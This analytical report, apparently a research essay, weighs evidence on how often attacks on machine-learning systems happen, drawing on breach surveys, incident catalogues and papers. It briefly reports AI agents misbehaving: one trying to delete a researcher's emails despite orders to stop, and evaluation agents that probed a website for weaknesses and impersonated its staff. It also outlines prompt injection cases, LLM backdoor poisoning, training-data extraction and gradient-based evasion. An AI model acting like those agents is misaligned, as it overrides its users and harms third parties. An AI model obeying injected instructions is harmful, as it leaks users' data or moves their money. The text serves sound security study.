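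Mistaken answers are likely in the IBM study because the interviewees classified their own cases. A head of finance may not know the difference between model inversion and someone reading a database through a chatbot, since both give an attacker private data. Interviewees may also misremember what happened. Organisations in the 2025 edition took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, so an interviewee might be describing an intrusion that began a year earlier. An interviewee who had since read about prompt injection might apply that label to an event they originally understood as a stolen password.

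Rewording a survey question when reporting the answers can also change what the result means. One chart in IBM's 2025 edition gives the question as "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?", and 20% said yes. In the key findings, the same 20% "suffered a breach due to security incidents involving shadow AI". An organisation could have had such an incident and a breach with an unrelated cause, so a yes to the printed question doesn't show that shadow AI led to the breach.

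IBM's figures for AI-enabled attacks are similarly ambiguous. In the 2025 edition, these attacks made up 16% of all breaches. For 2026, IBM's global press release reports one in four *malicious* breaches and calls this a 56% increase, while IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) describes the result as more than one in four *organisations*. If about half of breaches are malicious, as in 2025, a quarter of the malicious ones would be only about an eighth of the total, so AI-enabled attacks' share of all breaches might have fallen rather than risen.

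### When respondents describe the attack

Researchers can check a "yes" answer by asking the person what happened. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues did this in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an anonymous survey of 139 people who worked with machine learning. The survey predates the spread of chatbots and didn't cover prompt injection, so it can't be used to estimate current numbers. It is still useful because the researchers read and classified the written answers themselves.

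Twenty-four respondents, or 17.3%, answered yes to the question "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" They then had to describe the most severe case. Eight of them had experienced more than four circumventions.

| What the 24 people described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
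| Other ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five answers, 3.6% of the sample, described attacks on machine learning, and some of those are doubtful. Two concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the poisoning answers was too vague to judge. The other two answers described attacks that needed none of the mathematics in the research literature. In one, job-seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. In the other, a partner company's staff who feared automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

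Ten of the 139, about 7%, said yes but then described something else. That is close to the one in twelve in the invented example above, though the comparison is loose. "Circumvention" is much vaguer than the attack types IBM lists, and a data breach is a fair answer to a question about it. Still, the result shows how far a headline percentage can fall once somebody reads the descriptions.

The survey probably also missed some attacks. Respondents described only their most severe case, so one who had suffered a serious data breach might not have mentioned a minor evasion attack. When the researchers later asked about membership inference, one participant described users who tested which comments triggered a spam filter and shared the results so that others could get past it. This is evasion, or at least preparation for it, rather than membership inference. Another participant described a model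 that got worse because one family of malware had dominated its training data. This resembled poisoning, but the participant blamed a badly configured filter.

The sample is biased in both directions. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and through online communities, including one for a software toolkit that defends models against attack. Its members presumably care about the subject more than most. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or the topic didn't concern them. But only about 50 of the 139 respondents worked on models that had been in production for a year or more, and 35 were academics without industry experience, so many had nothing in use for an outsider to attack. The question also set no time limit, so 3.6% is the share who had ever seen such an attack and can't be compared with IBM's twelve-month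 figures.

Other early studies recorded practitioners' fears more than their experience of attacks. Grosse and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020. The organisations generally saw attacks on machine learning as futuristic. They feared poisoning most, but were more concerned with traditional security. Bieringer, Grosse and others later interviewed 15 practitioners and found some rudimentary attacks on systems in use.

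How worried people are about attacks is a poor measure of how often attacks happen. In the 2022 survey, people who had experienced a circumvention were not measurably more worried about any of the attacks than people who hadn't, but people who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried. The survey also included an invented threat, in which training data contains a pattern that deletes the model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, which suggests that a few people are likely to report concern about any alarming term on a list.

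### How IBM and Verizon can both be right

The difference comes mainly from what each team asked, whom it asked and what it counted as a breach. Timing does not explain it, because the two IBM editions together cover the whole of Verizon's study year.

Many of the AI breaches IBM reports would be recorded under other categories in a dataset like Verizon's. A compromised plug-in might appear there as an exploited vulnerability, and a cloud misconfiguration as an error by staff. Ponemon's interviewees could say that an AI application was involved because they knew what the system was for, but the records that reach Verizon often lack that detail.

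If IBM's 21% share applied to Verizon's 22,625 breaches, about 4,750 of them would be AI breaches, more than began with phishing. Verizon's team is unlikely to have seen thousands of cases clearly labelled as AI and never mentioned them. Either most of the records don't mention the AI system, or IBM's share is too high for Verizon's ransomware-heavy mix of cases, or, probably, both.

IBM's 2025 shares imply that 2.2% of breaches involved prompt injection. The same share of Verizon's breaches would be about 500. If attackers reached sensitive data in 31% of those, as in IBM's AI breaches generally, about 155 would meet Verizon's stricter definition. Verizon knows the specific kind of asset in only 43% of its breaches, which would leave about 67 cases, or 0.3% of the dataset. This calculation is crude, because the percentages come from different groups and may not be independent of one another.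 Still, IBM's prompt injection figure could be correct and Verizon's analysts would have only a few dozen recognisable cases, and only if the contributors had recorded that a model was involved.

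## Attacks documented outside the breach studies

Verizon's codes and IBM's survey answers reduce each case to a few words, so it is hard to check what happened. Public catalogues of AI incidents describe cases individually. The two best known are MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Some of their entries are undoubtedly attacks on machine learning, but most of the entries in the two catalogues combined are not.

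### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE started ATLAS with Microsoft in 2020 and modelled it on MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, ATLAS reuses 14 of ATT&CK's categories and adds two of its own, one for gaining access to a model and one for preparing an attack on it. ATLAS also includes case studies that show the techniques in use.

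Outsiders can propose case studies for MITRE ATLAS, but few have been accepted. The security company Trend Micro counted 31 accepted between 2020 and 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 for September 2025, and CyberDefenders gives 57 for May 2026. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives a total of 68, probably for a later release, since it also lists more techniques.

The rise from 33 to 57 case studies in eight months could be mostly due to MITRE's work on expanding the catalogue, rather than to a wave of attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that added more than 20 case studies with help from 16 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Verizon Business.

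MITRE also labels each technique by the evidence behind it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. The labels don't measure how often a technique has been used, because one incident and a thousand would both make it "realized".

The case studies mix attacks with exercises, although CyberDefenders describes all 57 as real attacks. Its opening example is a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's internal attack team sent queries to a company model that allocated cloud resources until it could build a working copy. The team then looked for inputs that fooled the copy and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The exercise involved both extraction and evasion, and it worked on a production system. It fails only the intent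 test, because Microsoft was attacking its own system.

Trend Micro contributed a case study of how a supply-chain compromise *could* poison a model during development, so the case may not have had a victim. Other cases had real attackers but fail the model test. Some of the recent malicious attacks that Liaghati (2025) described in her talk *MITRE ATLAS* targeted the systems that host AI, not the model itself.

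ATLAS may also be missing some real attacks. In September 2024, MITRE (2024) launched a separate service that lets trusted contributors exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. A company that has shared a case in confidence may not want a public case study as well.

### Raff and colleagues' eight cases

In their review of "real-world" cases, Raff and colleagues left out ATLAS cases with no other detailed account and cases carried out by hand, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They then added some well-known research presented as practical or "real-world", which brought the total to eight cases. The last column below applies the four tests of the counting rule.

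| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's malware detector | Researchers made malware resemble files that the product trusted | Demonstration |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Researchers imitated the model and used the imitation to get past it | Demonstration |
| Translation service | Researchers trained a copy on its translations | Demonstration |
| Face recognition | Researchers put a printed pattern on a hat to avoid recognition | Demonstration |
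| Speaker verification | Researchers played a sound that made the system accept the wrong person | Demonstration |
| Facial-recognition company | A misconfigured web service exposed training data and code | Not an attack on a model |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed a face check with deepfakes | Attack in the wild |
| Google and Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | Disputed |

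The tax office case is the only clear attack. The office used facial recognition to confirm who was submitting invoices. The fraudsters stole photographs of other people and animated them with deepfake software, so that the faces responded as a live person's would. They then billed the government under the stolen identities. MITRE puts the losses at more than USD 77 million. The case meets all four tests: the fraudsters meant to steal, the system was in use, they gained access through the face-recognition model, and the model accepted the wrong people. But nothing in the account suggests that the tax office lost any data, so there would be no reason to include the attack in a study of breaches.

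The Google case is the only one in which Raff and colleagues found nothing unrealistic. In 2011, Google presented evidence that Microsoft was tracking people's searches through browsers and extensions and using what it learned to copy Google's results for Bing. Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described, and nobody took legal action. Even on Google's account, it is doubtful that this was model extraction, because Microsoft would have been watching other people's queries and copying some of Google's results rather than the system that ranks them.

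One case in eight is a poor estimate of the proportion of real attacks in ATLAS, because Raff and colleagues removed some cases from the catalogue and added others from elsewhere, and ATLAS has grown a great deal since. Their exclusions also affected the result for poisoning. They looked for poisoning by attackers with little or no inside knowledge and found no examples. But they had already excluded Tay, which is an example under the counting rule, since the Twitter users who corrupted it had no inside knowledge.

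The academic surveys they consulted have the same problem. One, by Deldjoo and colleagues, covers attacks on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, and documents no real-world attack. Yet sellers buy fake reviews to push their products up the rankings. If the recommender learns from reviews, this is a crude form of poisoning, though it uses none of the algorithms such surveys cover.

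### Do most companies need robust models?

Raff and colleagues use this review to argue more broadly that most real applications have no immediate need for a robust model, meaning one that attackers can't reliably fool. They divide attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows.

| | Attacker can only send queries | Attacker knows some details | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
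| Extraction and inversion | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

An attacker who knows everything about a model has probably already broken into the company, and usually has easier ways to do damage. To change a patient's diagnosis, for example, it would be simpler to edit the medical record than to subtly alter a scan so that the model misreads it. Partial knowledge makes evasion much less reliable. In one set of experiments that Raff and colleagues cite, evasion worked every time for attackers with full knowledge but at most 33% of the time for those without it.

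They call inversion "solvable" because of differential privacy, a technique that adds enough randomness to the results that an outsider can't tell whether any one person's record was included. Against poisoning, a company can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, so that any later change shows up. It can also go back to an earlier version of the data, and neither defence requires a robust model.

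A robust model is less accurate than an ordinary one, and training it can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

The argument depends heavily on p, the fraction of predictions that are attacks. Raff and colleagues set p at about zero for five of the nine combinations in the table, and they acknowledge that the values reflect their own judgement. They think nobody has observed attacks with full knowledge in the wild probably because such attacks are difficult. That is plausible, but there would be just as few observations if the attacks were hard to notice, and p could then be well above zero.

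A small p can also be enough to justify robustness if the mistakes are expensive. The break-even rule given earlier, z = A × p, assumes that all mistakes cost the same. Suppose instead that a mistake caused by an attacker costs k times as much as an ordinary one. Leaving out the cost of training, the accuracy a company can afford to lose becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

Take a model that is 95% accurate and faces one attack in every 10,000 predictions.

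| Cost of an attacker's mistake (k) | Accuracy worth giving up (z) |
|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary mistake | 0.01 percentage points |
| 100 times as much | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1,000 times as much | 8.6 percentage points |

For a bank that loses whole loans to fraudsters, robustness could therefore be worth paying for even though attacks are rare. Raff and colleagues largely accept this and recommend planning for robustness at banks, in government and at companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also make an exception for software that runs on the customer's own machine, such as antivirus, because an attacker can buy a copy and reverse-engineer it. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve everything except the models' robustness.

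Their reasoning about extraction has held up less well. They question why anyone would steal a model when building one would be easier, and point out that copying a translation service with more than 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, once for each language pair. But a thief who only wants to translate between English and German needs to carry out the attack only once. The argument is also weaker for large language models, since a single model covers many languages and tasks and is very expensive to train from scratch.

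Whether a company needs a robust model is a separate question from whether anyone attacks it. Raff and colleagues would have protected the tax office with fingerprints, or by registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. That is probably good advice, but it would be just as good if such frauds happened every day, so their conclusion isn't evidence that attacks are rare.

### The AI Incident Database

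The AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of events than ATLAS. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The database therefore includes alleged incidents, whereas Verizon requires confirmation. An incident also doesn't need to involve an attacker, so the database includes robotaxi crashes and court filings with invented citations.

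Journalists, researchers and members of the public submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event together. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By mid-November, the most recent incident on its front page was number 1828.

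New entries are arriving faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 108 for the three months to the end of January 2026, and its August edition (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 for May to July. But Atherton warns against treating clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs, because they partly depend on what the editors were researching. For example, about fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo. After seeing reports of fake election videos there, he searched back through the local press for cases that foreign media had missed.

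Most entries describe people using AI to deceive other people. Deepfakes account for 179 of the 346 incidents logged in 2025, according to a Cybernews count reported by TechRound. In the August roundup, the largest groups are scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence operations, with 25. The group for AI agents and cybersecurity, where attacks on models would be most likely to appear, has only 11 entries.

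Even there, attacks on models are a minority. At least three of the 11 entries are AI-enabled attacks, including a case of ransomware run by a language model. In at least three others, nobody attacked a model. For example, an AI agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, despite her orders to stop. Three entries describe someone trying, or probably trying, to manipulate a model: a trading bot, a customer-support bot and a tool used by Brazilian courts.

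Other attacks on models may be filed under a different heading, because the database's editors group cases by the harm done rather than by the attacker's method. One scam entry concerns a gang in Ahmedabad that reportedly used deepfakes to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's Aadhaar, his Indian national identity record. This was evasion, much like the tax office fraud, if the deepfakes fooled an automated face check, but it was an AI-enabled attack on a person if they fooled a clerk. Someone searching the database for attacks on models could easily miss this entry.

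### Larger collections

Some collections are much bigger. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that held 9,218 incidents when *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reported 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. The OECD uses language models to sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Some of its entries combine several events, which makes them awkward to count. The paper argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound on harm. That may be true for AI harms in general, but it doesn't follow for attacks on models, because almost all the entries could be about something else.

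*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a collection of 7,714 incidents to test a well-known list of risks to language model software. Of the 6,639 that the researchers could classify, 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities. An entry in these databases means that somebody found a flaw, often a researcher who reported it so that the supplier could fix it, and doesn't by itself show that an attacker used it. The other 342 came from a database of AI harms and controversies, which includes news summaries on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes.

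The researchers also tried their classification on a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, and it reproduced only 26% of the labels. That agreement is too low to rely on such a collection for the relative frequency of different attacks.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) lists 93 distinct threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The abstract describes the ATLAS material as "real-world incidents", although ATLAS includes exercises like Microsoft's. Each threat is a kind of attack rather than a single event, so the 12 from the AI Incident Database could represent 12 attacks or many more.

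### Four cases from 2026

The trading bot is the clearest of the recent cases. According to the August roundup, a user of the social network X reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code on 4 May 2026 that made a bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, transfer USD 200,000 in digital tokens. If the report is right, this was a successful prompt injection and meets all four tests. The user took money at someone else's expense, the bot was live, and the attack worked through the model. But it isn't a breach by Verizon's definition, because no data was disclosed. IBM's survey would probably not count it either, because no confidential records were put at risk.

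Raff and colleagues' general advice would have worked here, although they did not write about prompt injection. If a person had had to approve every large transfer, the thief could have fooled the model without getting the money.

Meta's support bot reportedly enabled people to take over high-profile Instagram accounts at the end of May, according to the roundup. The takeovers meet the tests for intent, real use and effect on the service, but whether they meet the model test depends on how the attackers got access. If they got the bot to give them access against its instructions, they attacked the model. If the bot was following its instructions and the software behind it failed to check who owned an account, the fault was in ordinary software. A Verizon coder would not need to settle this, because the case would be a breach either way if the intruders were able to read private messages.

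In the Brazilian case, someone hid instructions in a petition to a labour court, apparently to manipulate Galileu, an AI tool. The title says only that the petition "tried" to manipulate Galileu, so this prompt injection fails the effect test and counts as an attempt. It still shows that prompt injection has been used outside security research, in an ordinary legal dispute.

The fourth case comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which published its own account of what happened to it in late October. The AI Incident Database lists the case as number 1828. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, was running evaluations with AI agents built on publicly available models. In three events, the agents interacted with Epoch's staff and website. They tried to exploit weaknesses in the site and impersonated staff. At least the first event happened without Epoch's approval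 or any warning from Trajectory. Epoch did not name the models because it had not confirmed for itself which ones were involved.

This incident resembles the Hugging Face intrusion but was much smaller. The agents targeted a website and the people who ran it, so the case fails the model test. It would count as an AI-enabled attack if a test that got out of control can count as an attack.

### Attacks too ordinary for a catalogue

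Catalogues favour cases that are new or newsworthy, and the most common attacks may be neither. One reason Raff and colleagues give for not worrying about sophisticated evasion is that criminals can already get malware past modern antivirus products by "packing" it, which disguises its contents. Packing tools are cheap and widely available. But if the antivirus product relies on a machine learning model, packing is an evasion attack on that model, even if the attacker doesn't know the model is there.

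Spammers have long added harmless words to emails so that filters let them through, a trick the Cylance researchers in effect rediscovered. Filters have used machine learning for more than twenty years, so spammers have probably been attacking models for just as long. No catalogue would list each message separately, and a breach study wouldn't include them, because a spam email that reaches an inbox doesn't disclose any data. If one leads to a breach, the investigator will most likely record it as phishing.

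Not every disguised file or spam message should be counted as an attack on machine learning. Packing also defeats older antivirus methods that compare files with a list of known malware, and a filter may block a message because of its sender without any model reading the text. To separate these cases, an analyst would have to know which part of the defence failed.

The companies that run the models are in the best position to estimate p. Raff and colleagues recommend that they regularly check a random sample of their models' decisions by hand, which would put an upper limit on p. For example, if a payment company rechecked 10,000 random approvals and found five in which a fraudster had disguised the transaction to get it past the model, p would be about 0.05%. That is much better evidence than the number of payments the model blocked, because a blocked payment is a failed attempt. The check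 would miss any fraud that also fooled the human reviewers.

Other attacks need different evidence, and for most of them attempts are easier to count than successes.

| Attack | What an operator can easily count | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Items the filter stopped | A harmful item that got through and that someone later recognised |
| Model extraction | Accounts that send unusual numbers or kinds of queries | Enough answers to train a copy, or the copy itself |
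| Prompt injection | Pages, emails or files with hidden instructions | A record of the model obeying one |
| Malicious shared model | Uploaded files that a scanner flags | A user whose model then behaved differently |

Extraction, in which a customer trains a model on a service's answers, is hard for the service's operator to confirm. Raff and colleagues describe a customer of a translation service who seems to live in France but sends queries in many pairs of languages, none of them French. The operator can see this suspicious pattern, but the customer might be a linguist, or a company testing several services before buying one. The operator knows how many answers it sent but cannot directly see whether the customer trained a model on them. A very large number of queries from accounts with false names would make copying the most likely explanation, though proof might require access to the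 customer's training data.

The number of files flagged as malicious on model-sharing sites can be a poor guide to the number of victims, because a flagged file may be harmless or may never have been downloaded. Password stealers and similar files would also fail the model test.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps by matching public reports to operators' records. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database and could link 320 of them to one of 47 AI vendors. For the rest, it isn't obvious whose records to ask for.

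The evidence therefore varies widely by type of attack. Evasion is probably routine, and at least one case cost more than USD 77 million. There are a few named cases of prompt injection from 2026, with one reported loss of USD 200,000. For poisoning, Tay is still the clearest example after ten years, and the main harm was embarrassment for its owner. A 2022 survey of poisoning research by Wang and colleagues, cited by Raff and colleagues, found no real-life examples. About a dozen organisations told IBM that they had suffered data poisoning in a single year, but IBM published percentages without naming them, so nobody can check whether they all meant the same thing by the term.

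## How research attacks compare with attacks seen in practice

Thousands of papers study attacks on machine learning, but the breach studies and catalogues name only a handful of victims. The attacks in the breach data fall far short of a 2020 forecast by the consultancy Gartner, which predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model).

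*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to explain the mismatch. It argues that real attackers rely on simple tactics and rarely need the mathematics that fills research papers. The team members work at universities and at Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence.

### What computing a gradient involves

A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For example, a spam filter might add 0.8 to an email's score for every "prize", subtract 0.5 for every "meeting", and block anything above 1. Its gradient is the pair (0.8, −0.5). An email with two "prizes" scores 1.6 and is blocked, but an attacker who knows the gradient can lower the score to 0.6 by adding "meeting" twice. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and its gradient differs from one input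 to the next, but a computer can still calculate it quickly. The attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the model gives a wrong answer.

An exact calculation requires the model's parameters. Without them, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one number in the input at a time and comparing the results:

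gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h.

Here L is the model's error, and x + h·eᵢ is the input with its i-th number increased by a small amount h. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, so estimating the gradient once this way takes about 150,000 queries. Much of the research is about reducing that number. An attacker can also compute gradients on a substitute model, use them to alter the input, and hope that the altered input fools the real model too.

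### Evidence from Facebook, a security company and two contests

Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which check whether a script is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether it behaves unlike a normal user, and finally what the post contains. The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the content layer. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer caught the post, and the same post may lead to a ban, a removal, a CAPTCHA or no response for a while. It is hard to estimate a gradient from such feedback, and the first layer is meant to stop anyone from sending thousands of queries. Spammers also need to post in volume, because a single post earns almost nothing on average, and this makes them easier to detect.

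This account explains why a gradient attack on Facebook would be difficult. It includes no count of attacks, so it can't show that nobody has tried.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples in real data. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined web pages from a security company whose phishing detector checks screenshots for logos, login forms and other signs of imitation. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these by eye, until they had 100 that could be adversarial examples. They discarded pages that were only unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a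 new logo.

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires a gradient. The tricks can't be too crude, because a page that fools the detector still has to fool the visitor. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues examined how users perceive such pages.

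However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A gradient attack that worked well would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would have seen it. The study is good evidence that phishers use crude evasion, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated evasion. Under the counting rule, the pages clearly pass the tests for intent, real use and model. Whether they pass the effect test depends on whether the detector's uncertainty counts as misbehavior.

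The third case study is a 2021 contest to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, with as few queries as possible. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners needed 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982, so by query count, the usual research measure, the winners' attack was far more efficient. But the winners were a team of two and finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth-placed team probably automated most of its attack.

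Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a count of queries doesn't show how much time and expertise an attack takes. The contest may have made expertise look more important than it is. The winners wrote that they had considered an automated attack that copies the detectors' behaviour, but dropped the idea because it takes many queries and the ranking favoured entrants who used fewer. A criminal isn't ranked that way and might prefer the automated attack.

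In a 2020 malware contest described in an appendix, the best detector stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. Its designers had added a layer to defend against attackers who probe it with queries. The winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued on Twitter in 2022 that building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern costs more than finding an altered input. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale.

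### What the researchers had been studying

The same paper reviews 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them, drawn from the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Those conferences published 1,549 papers in total, according to the slides for Apruzzese and colleagues' 2023 talk. Of the 88, 63% used image data and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20% experimented on a real system. About 89% considered only deep learning (large neural networks), although many companies run simpler models on tables of data.

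More than a quarter of the papers never mentioned costs. Only three gave a figure in money, and those figures covered expenses but not working time. The papers also define terms differently. Some define a "white-box" attacker, meaning one with full knowledge of the model, as also having the training data, and others don't, so two success rates with the same label may describe different attacks.

The paper urges researchers to consider the whole system around a model and to account for the attacker's labour. Its title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, which ends, "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!" More recent papers repeat the finding without testing it again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues to say there is no concrete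 evidence that a real intruder has used gradients. It adds that outsiders can neither see such a detector's parameters nor query it freely. This is a good reason to expect few gradient attacks on these detectors, but the paper does not look for new cases.

### How many systems give attackers enough access

An attack from a research paper can work only if the attacker has the access to the target that the paper assumes. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) measured how often AI systems in industry allow that access. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry who could reach the training data, the model and its outputs. Respondents with several projects answered for just one. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks.

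| Attack | What outsiders need | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Access to the training data, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge | The model's parameters, and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion by queries | The ability to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing (extraction) | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
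| Membership inference (inversion) | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (inversion) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

In attribute inference, an attacker works out general properties of the training data. The shares describe systems on which an outsider could try the attack, whether or not anyone has. They may be too low, because the questionnaire grouped clients with employees rather than outsiders. A criminal who signs up as a client could reach more systems than the table suggests.

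Query limits tend towards extremes. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6% allowed an unlimited number. Only 13.3% set a finite limit of 100 or more, although most published attacks need a number of queries in that range. Judging by these limits alone, an attack that needs 100,000 queries would work on about 17% of the systems, one that needs 1,000 on 24%, and one that needs 100 on 29%. Reducing the queries an attack needs by a factor of 1,000 therefore less than doubles the number of systems it would work on.

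The assumptions about poisoning were further from practice. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed an attacker who altered 10 to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Grosse and colleagues found that companies usually took either a large part of their data from public sources or none, so shares of 10 to 30% were the rarest. Of the respondents with closed training data, 47% said that none of it came from public sources. But attackers can poison public data before a company collects it, without access to the company. They could also poison a model that other developers build on, and 48% of all respondents adapted models made by someone else.

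The margin of error is about six percentage points, and all answers are self-reported. Respondents could describe only the routes they knew about, so real exposure may be higher.

### What recent demonstrations achieved

Attackers rarely have full knowledge of a model, but they can sometimes download it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on Gmail's malware scanning. Gmail uses a small model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to a suitable detector. Google had released Magika publicly, so the researchers could compute gradients on their own machines. They misled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. Google has since deployed a hardened version. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20% of the time. In response to the claim that real attackers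 don't compute gradients, the researchers say they expect that such an attacker could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat.

Attacks that succeed in the laboratory don't always work as well on live services. Papers on image classifiers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu, 2025) tested such attacks directly on commercial cloud services and found them less effective. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

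Recent research suggests that an attacker needs very little data to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase. For the largest model, 250 documents were roughly 0.00016% of the training text, which suggests that attackers don't need the 10 to 30% used in older papers. The researchers trained these models themselves and never put them into service. Their experiment shows that planting a backdoor is easy once the documents are in the training data, but it doesn't test whether the documents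 would get past a company's data filtering.

Researchers have extracted training data from a live product. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used ordinary customer access to ChatGPT and spent about USD 200 on queries. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that the model had memorised word for word. In this report's terms, this is model inversion. Most of what an attacker could get this way would be text from the public web, which may explain why nobody seems to be doing it for profit.

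In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and documents. The attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email and send internal data to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. The demonstration proved that the attack could work but didn't measure how often it would.

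All of these demonstrations fail the intent test, so they belong in the left-hand column of the comparison below.

| Attack | Demonstrated on real systems | Confirmed in the wild | Confirmed at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes, including Gmail and commercial antivirus | Yes: the Chinese tax office fraud, phishing pages | Crude evasion is probably routine, but nobody has published a prevalence |
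| Poisoning | Mostly on models that researchers trained themselves | Yes, but barely: Tay | No |
| Model extraction | Yes, on a commercial translation service | Alleged, not proven | No |
| Model inversion | Yes, on ChatGPT | No named victim | No |
| Prompt injection | Yes, on Copilot | Yes, if the report about the Grok-linked trading bot is right | No |

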